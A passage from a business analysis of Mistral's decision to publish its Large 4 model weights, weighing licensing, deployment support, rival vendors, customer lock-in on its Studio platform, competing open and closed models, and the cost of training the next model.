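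These customers may only want a private copy of the model, which Mistral could give them under contract without publishing the weights. It did something similar with Large 2, its main large model until December 2025, by requiring companies to get its agreement before using the model commercially. Annualised revenue grew twentyfold in the year to February 2026, and Mistral's largest model was under those terms for about ten of those twelve months. Its smaller free models presumably helped, but the growth doesn't show that Mistral needed to give away the largest one.

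Public weights offer some things a private copy doesn't. A bank's engineers can test the model before talking to a salesperson, and the bank's right to use it doesn't depend on renewing a contract. Sacra's *OpenAI Open Weights Challenge Mistral* describes the open models as the top of Mistral's sales funnel: many people try them, and some later buy a paid product. Open weights probably bring Mistral customers, but more by starting sales conversations than by deciding the largest contracts.

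### Help with running and adapting the model

In its description of Large 3, Mistral warned that the model can be "challenging to deploy efficiently with constrained resources or at scale", and Large 4 has over 50% more parameters.

Besides serving the model themselves, Mensch recommends that companies move their data into open systems, set strict access rules and keep training their models on their own work. He admits that this means rebuilding all of a company's IT. Mistral sells help with this, so he has an interest in saying so, but the access rules are difficult. An employee who asks an assistant about "restructuring plans" might get a list of colleagues who are about to lose their jobs, because somebody left the file in an open folder. The assistant searches more thoroughly than employees did, so it can find files they missed.

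The hedge fund Bridgewater, for example, worked with Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI start-up, to adapt the open model Qwen3-235B by training it on the fund's own investors' judgements. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*, the adapted model was 84.7% accurate on financial documents, compared with 78.2% for the best closed model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. The two companies ran the comparison themselves and both have products to sell, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

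The example supports the second premise, because even a wealthy hedge fund worked with an AI company on this. It is less encouraging for Mistral, because the fund used Alibaba's model and got help from Thinking Machines Lab.

Customers may also come to need less help from Mistral. Mistral AI recommends serving its models with vLLM, a free program that many engineers already know. In Mistral's November announcement, CMA CGM's vice-president for AI says the company already expects its own staff and partners to take over some of the building from Mistral's engineers. Mistral promised its customers this, but it means Mistral can't count on selling each of them the same amount of engineering every year.

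### Mistral or another supplier

Companies can already buy support for Mistral's models from other vendors. Red Hat, best known for its version of Linux, supports Large 3 on its own software for running models. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* notes that the model works with the standard version of vLLM. Mistral's *Deployment* lists six cloud services that offer its models, including those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank whose security team has already approved Amazon can add a Mistral model there without taking on a new supplier.

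Large 4's licence protects Mistral more than Large 3's did, because a company that sells access to the model needs Mistral's agreement. But the restriction applies to hosting, so it probably wouldn't stop Red Hat from supporting a bank that runs Large 4 on its own machines, or Capgemini from adapting the model there. The licence therefore protects Mistral's income from inference much better than its income from software and engineering.

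Mistral's main advantage over these firms is that it knows how it made the model. "There's obviously some trade secrets that we keep," Mensch told Fortune (2025), and he linked them to Mistral's work with customers. For example, a model that trains only on a bank's payment reviews may get worse at other tasks. One remedy is to mix in some of the original training data, which Mistral has and Capgemini presumably doesn't. This advantage matters for extensive retraining, but hardly matters for connecting a model to an invoice system, which is what many companies need.

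Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, argues in TechTarget's *Mistral’s €3B round shows value beyond AI benchmarks* that open weights alone do not set Mistral apart, because companies can also host and customise OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The larger of these fits on a single H100 GPU, according to Sacra, while the compressed version of Large 4 needs four newer GPUs. A company that wants a private model for simple work can therefore get a cheaper one from a better-known supplier.

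Volk thinks Mistral has to compete on the combination of its models, its European relationships and its skill at getting systems to work. That seems right, so the third premise depends more on Mistral's sales and engineering staff than on the weights. US investors own about 30% of Mistral, according to The Decoder, which may matter to buyers who value a European supplier.

### Building a substitute for Studio

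The hardest case for Mistral is a company that uses the model and pays Mistral nothing. A European insurer with good engineers could download Large 4, serve it with vLLM and run its processes on its own copy of Temporal, the open-source engine that Studio's workflows run on. The licence allows this if the insurer uses the model internally and no company in its group sells access to models.

The insurer would have to replace the rest of Studio itself.

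| What Studio supplies | What the insurer could start from | What it would still have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Workflows that survive crashes | Temporal | Forms for employees, live output from the model and a readable record of each run |
| The agent loop | An open-source agent framework | Crash recovery, step limits and rules for subagents |
| Sandboxes | Docker | A service that creates, isolates and deletes one for each session |
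| Connectors | MCP servers | Sign-in for each employee and permissions for each team |
| Document search | PostgreSQL with a search extension | Regular updates, and checks on who may read what |
| Approvals and guardrails | Temporal's signals | The policies, and screens for reviewers |
| Traces and evaluations | OpenTelemetry and a monitoring tool | Test cases, scoring and comparison of versions |
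| Prompts and skills | Git | A way to switch versions without redeploying the code |
| App hosting | The insurer's web servers | Links between each app and its agents and workflows |

None of these is especially difficult to build, and outsiders have already built some. Union.ai offers an add-on for Flyte, an alternative to Temporal. *Mistral Agents*, Union.ai's guide to the add-on, includes an example in which an agent crashes on its first attempt and reuses its completed turns on the second. The larger job is to make all the parts work together and keep them secure as each one changes.

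Suppose building the platform takes six engineers one year, at $200,000 each, and maintaining it then takes two. Over three years the insurer would spend $2 million. If Studio cost $700,000 a year, the insurer would spend $2.1 million over the same period but have its first application running much sooner. Building a platform makes little sense for an insurer with one or two applications. An insurer that plans 30 applications over ten years, or whose Studio bill rises with use, could save a lot by building its own.

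Coding agents make the insurer's choice more attractive every year. Mistral advertises that Vibe, Claude Code or Codex can build systems on Studio for its customers. The same agents can write the code that joins Temporal to vLLM, and the insurer could run its coding agent on Large 4 without paying fees. It would still need people to review the system's security and handle failures at night, so it would save less than the amount of agent-written code suggests. But if writing software keeps getting cheaper, Mistral will find it harder to charge for software that customers could write themselves.

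Mistral loses a sale to the insurer only if the insurer would otherwise have paid. If it would have chosen a free Chinese model, Mistral loses nothing, and the insurer's engineers learn Mistral's model and may later buy something. Suppose 100 large companies run Large 4 for free, and ten of them would otherwise have paid Mistral $500,000 a year each. The release then costs Mistral $5 million a year in lost sales, and three new contracts of $2 million each would more than make up for it. Giving away the weights can therefore make sense even if nearly everyone who downloads them never pays.

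### What a customer can take away from Studio

Unlike the insurer, a customer that starts on Studio and later wants to leave has systems that already depend on Mistral's software.

| Part of the customer's system | Can it move? |
|---|---|
| Weights of Large 4 | Yes |
| Tools written as Python functions | Yes, with small changes |
| MCP servers | Yes, to any agent that supports the standard |
| Prompts and skills | Yes, since they are mostly text |
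| Traces | Yes, if the customer exports them before Mistral deletes them |
| Workflow code | Partly, because the calls to Mistral's package need rewriting |
| Code that uses the Agents SDK | Only after rewriting for another harness |
| Sessions and workflow histories | The records can, but another system can't simply resume the work |
| Hosted apps | The developer's own code may, but not the hosting, sign-in or access controls |

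Mistral stores an agent's sessions even when the customer runs the agent on its own servers. It presents this as a convenience, since the customer doesn't have to run a database.

Suppose a bank decides to leave Studio while 200 payment reviews are waiting for an analyst. The new system can't resume them halfway, but the bank can send new alerts to it and keep Studio until the old reviews are finished. If each review may stay open for seven days, this delays the bank's departure by a week, which is tolerable. Old records are a bigger problem if auditors may ask for them years later, so the bank should copy them to its own storage from the start. Mistral AI says enterprise customers can also have the orchestration service deployed in their own cloud or on their own premises, which would keep workflow histories there.

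Apps are probably the hardest part to move, because they run only on Mistral's cloud. A bank with three workflows and no apps might leave within a month or two. A bank with 40 apps that 10,000 employees use every day would have to rebuild the apps and move the employees over, so it might reasonably accept a price rise instead.

If Studio were very easy to leave, Mistral would have to win each customer again at every renewal, but making it very hard to leave would give Mistral the same leverage over its customers that Mensch warns about. In practice, Studio is somewhere in between. Mistral's documentation index lists a guide for switching from OpenAI with "minimal code changes", and that compatibility also makes it easier to switch back.

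Mistral has also just given its existing customers a reason to consider its rivals. Developers who used the older Agents API have to rewrite their agents for the new SDK, and they could rewrite them for a rival's harness with similar effort. Customers stay on a platform partly because they dislike rewriting working code, and Mistral weakens that reason to stay each time it replaces a product.

### Rival open models on Mistral's own service

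Since August 2026 Mistral has also sold inference on other developers' open models. It started with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it says it serves unmodified. By November it had added GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These models include the closest rivals to Large 4 in Mistral's coding tests.

One explanation is that Mistral cares more about the platform than about whose model runs on it. Mistral AI says that AI systems now combine several models, and that customers want to use them all under the same regional controls. Mensch had taken a similar view in Davos in January. Stellar Moments' *Arthur Mensch on Why AI's Real Value Lies in Customization, Not Models* (2026) summarises him as saying that the value is in customisation and control over deployment, not in the model itself.

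A less flattering explanation is that Mistral's own models weren't good enough. Mistral had not yet released Large 4 when it added GLM-5.2. TechCentral.ie expected customers to use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM-5.2 for complex coding, which suggests a gap in the area Mistral now promotes most. GLM-5.2 cost $1.40 per million input tokens, according to The Next Web, twice what Mistral now charges for Large 4.

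Both explanations are probably right, at different times. In August Mistral needed a better coding model than it had. By November Large 4 had caught up with GLM-5.3 on coding, but Mistral still offered the Chinese models, so it must see some value in giving customers a choice.

Mistral didn't need Z.ai's permission to sell access to GLM-5.2, because Z.ai put no restrictions on its use, but Z.ai would need a licence from Mistral to sell access to Large 4. Mistral has good commercial reasons for requiring a licence, though it benefits from Z.ai's decision not to require one.

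If customers can get open weights, European data centres and Studio with GLM-5.3, Mistral needs other reasons to pay to train its own model. One is that some governments and defence companies won't use a Chinese model, however well it performs. Another is that Z.ai could stop publishing its weights, or publish the next ones under a licence like Mistral's. Mistral also couldn't offer the same deep customisation on a model whose training data it has never seen. These are good reasons to keep training models, but they would apply almost as well if Mistral kept the weights private and gave copies only to paying customers.

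### Rival platforms and stronger closed models

Studio also competes with the agent platforms of companies whose best models are closed. OpenAI's and Microsoft's agent tools can pause for a person's approval too, so Studio isn't unusual in letting a company supervise its agents. It differs more clearly in the control it gives customers over the model.

| Supplier and model | Can it run on the customer's premises? | Can the customer keep it when the contract ends? |
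|---|---|---|
| Mistral, Large 4 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Gemini on an appliance | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, Claude | No | No |
| A large cloud, hosting an open model | Yes, if the customer downloads its own copy | Yes, if the licence covers the customer's use |

Google's appliance, a machine that runs Gemini on the customer's own site, may be the most serious challenge to Mistral. Sacra says it competes directly with Mistral's on-premises products in Europe. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records in the building could use the appliance and still run a leading closed model. The hospital would depend on Google for updates and for permission to keep using the model, but many buyers may care much more about privacy than about being able to keep a model permanently.

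Sacra's *Mistral Building Europe's Sovereign Stack* argues that Mistral wins in Europe because a bank or ministry can get the weights, tools and support together and run them in its own data centre. Anthropic doesn't give customers its weights, but it sells Claude through Amazon's cloud, which makes buying simple for companies that already use that cloud. Mistral's difference from Anthropic matters only to customers who would run the model in their own data centres.

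The best argument for closed models is that they complete more tasks. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 beat Large 4 by about 20 percentage points. Suppose a company has 1,000 similar tasks, and each failure takes an engineer two hours at $100 an hour. Mythos would complete about 200 more tasks and save about $40,000. It would therefore be the better choice unless it cost over $40 more per task, which is far more than most tasks would cost in tokens.

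The Decoder argues that large general models have repeatedly beaten specialised ones in the specialists' own fields, as long as their training data covered the subject. Bridgewater's model did better because it learned from judgements that no other developer had. Anthropic or OpenAI could buy similar data and probably take back the lead.

Many buyers have already chosen closed models for coding. Anthropic had 42% of enterprise use in code generation and OpenAI had 21%, according to figures in Sacra's profile of Mistral that seem to date from 2025. Large 4 may have won back some of that use since then, but it is still well behind the models those customers can choose today.

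Mistral can compete well with stronger closed models for two kinds of work. Some companies can't send their data to a closed vendor, so they can't use the stronger model. For simple, frequent tasks such as reading invoices, companies usually choose the cheaper model. A bank might sensibly use a closed model for its programmers and Large 4 for its customers' records. Mistral would then have the bank as a customer but would miss out on coding, one of the largest uses of AI in business.

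### Paying for the next model

When Mistral set out its aims as a new company, it compared open AI models to Linux and Kubernetes, free software that many companies use to run their servers. Mistral predicted that open models would likewise overtake closed ones, thanks to "the power of community".

The comparison with Linux leaves out who pays for improvements. Developers at many companies write code for Linux, and everyone gets the result. Mistral has to pay for nearly all of Large 4's training, though outsiders can report faults and write tools. If BNP Paribas trains the model on its payment reviews, the trained version stays in the bank, and Mistral couldn't easily merge it into its next model even if the bank agreed.

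Mistral hasn't published what Large 4 cost. If it used all 3,800 GPUs for four months, and each rented for $5 an hour, the computing would have cost about $55 million. Failed experiments and researchers' salaries could easily make the total several times higher. Mistral can probably pay for a model like this from its revenue, but its planned data centres will cost far more.

Mistral will soon have to pay for another model. It deprecated GLM-5.2 less than eight weeks after adding it to its service, because Z.ai had released a better model. Large 4 may last longer, but Mistral sells its models as the best open ones from Europe, so it can't wait two years to replace them. It would also have to spend much more on each model to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, which charge for every use of their best models.

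How much Mistral can spend on training depends on what it sells as well as how much it sells. Volk warns that if every customer needs a lot of custom engineering, Mistral will grow more slowly and make less profit on each sale. If it kept 80 cents of each dollar from software but only 20 cents of each dollar from engineers' time, it would need about $69 million in software sales or $275 million in engineering work to cover a $55 million training run. The free weights therefore help Mistral much more if they lead companies to Studio than if they lead mainly to custom projects its engineers have to build.
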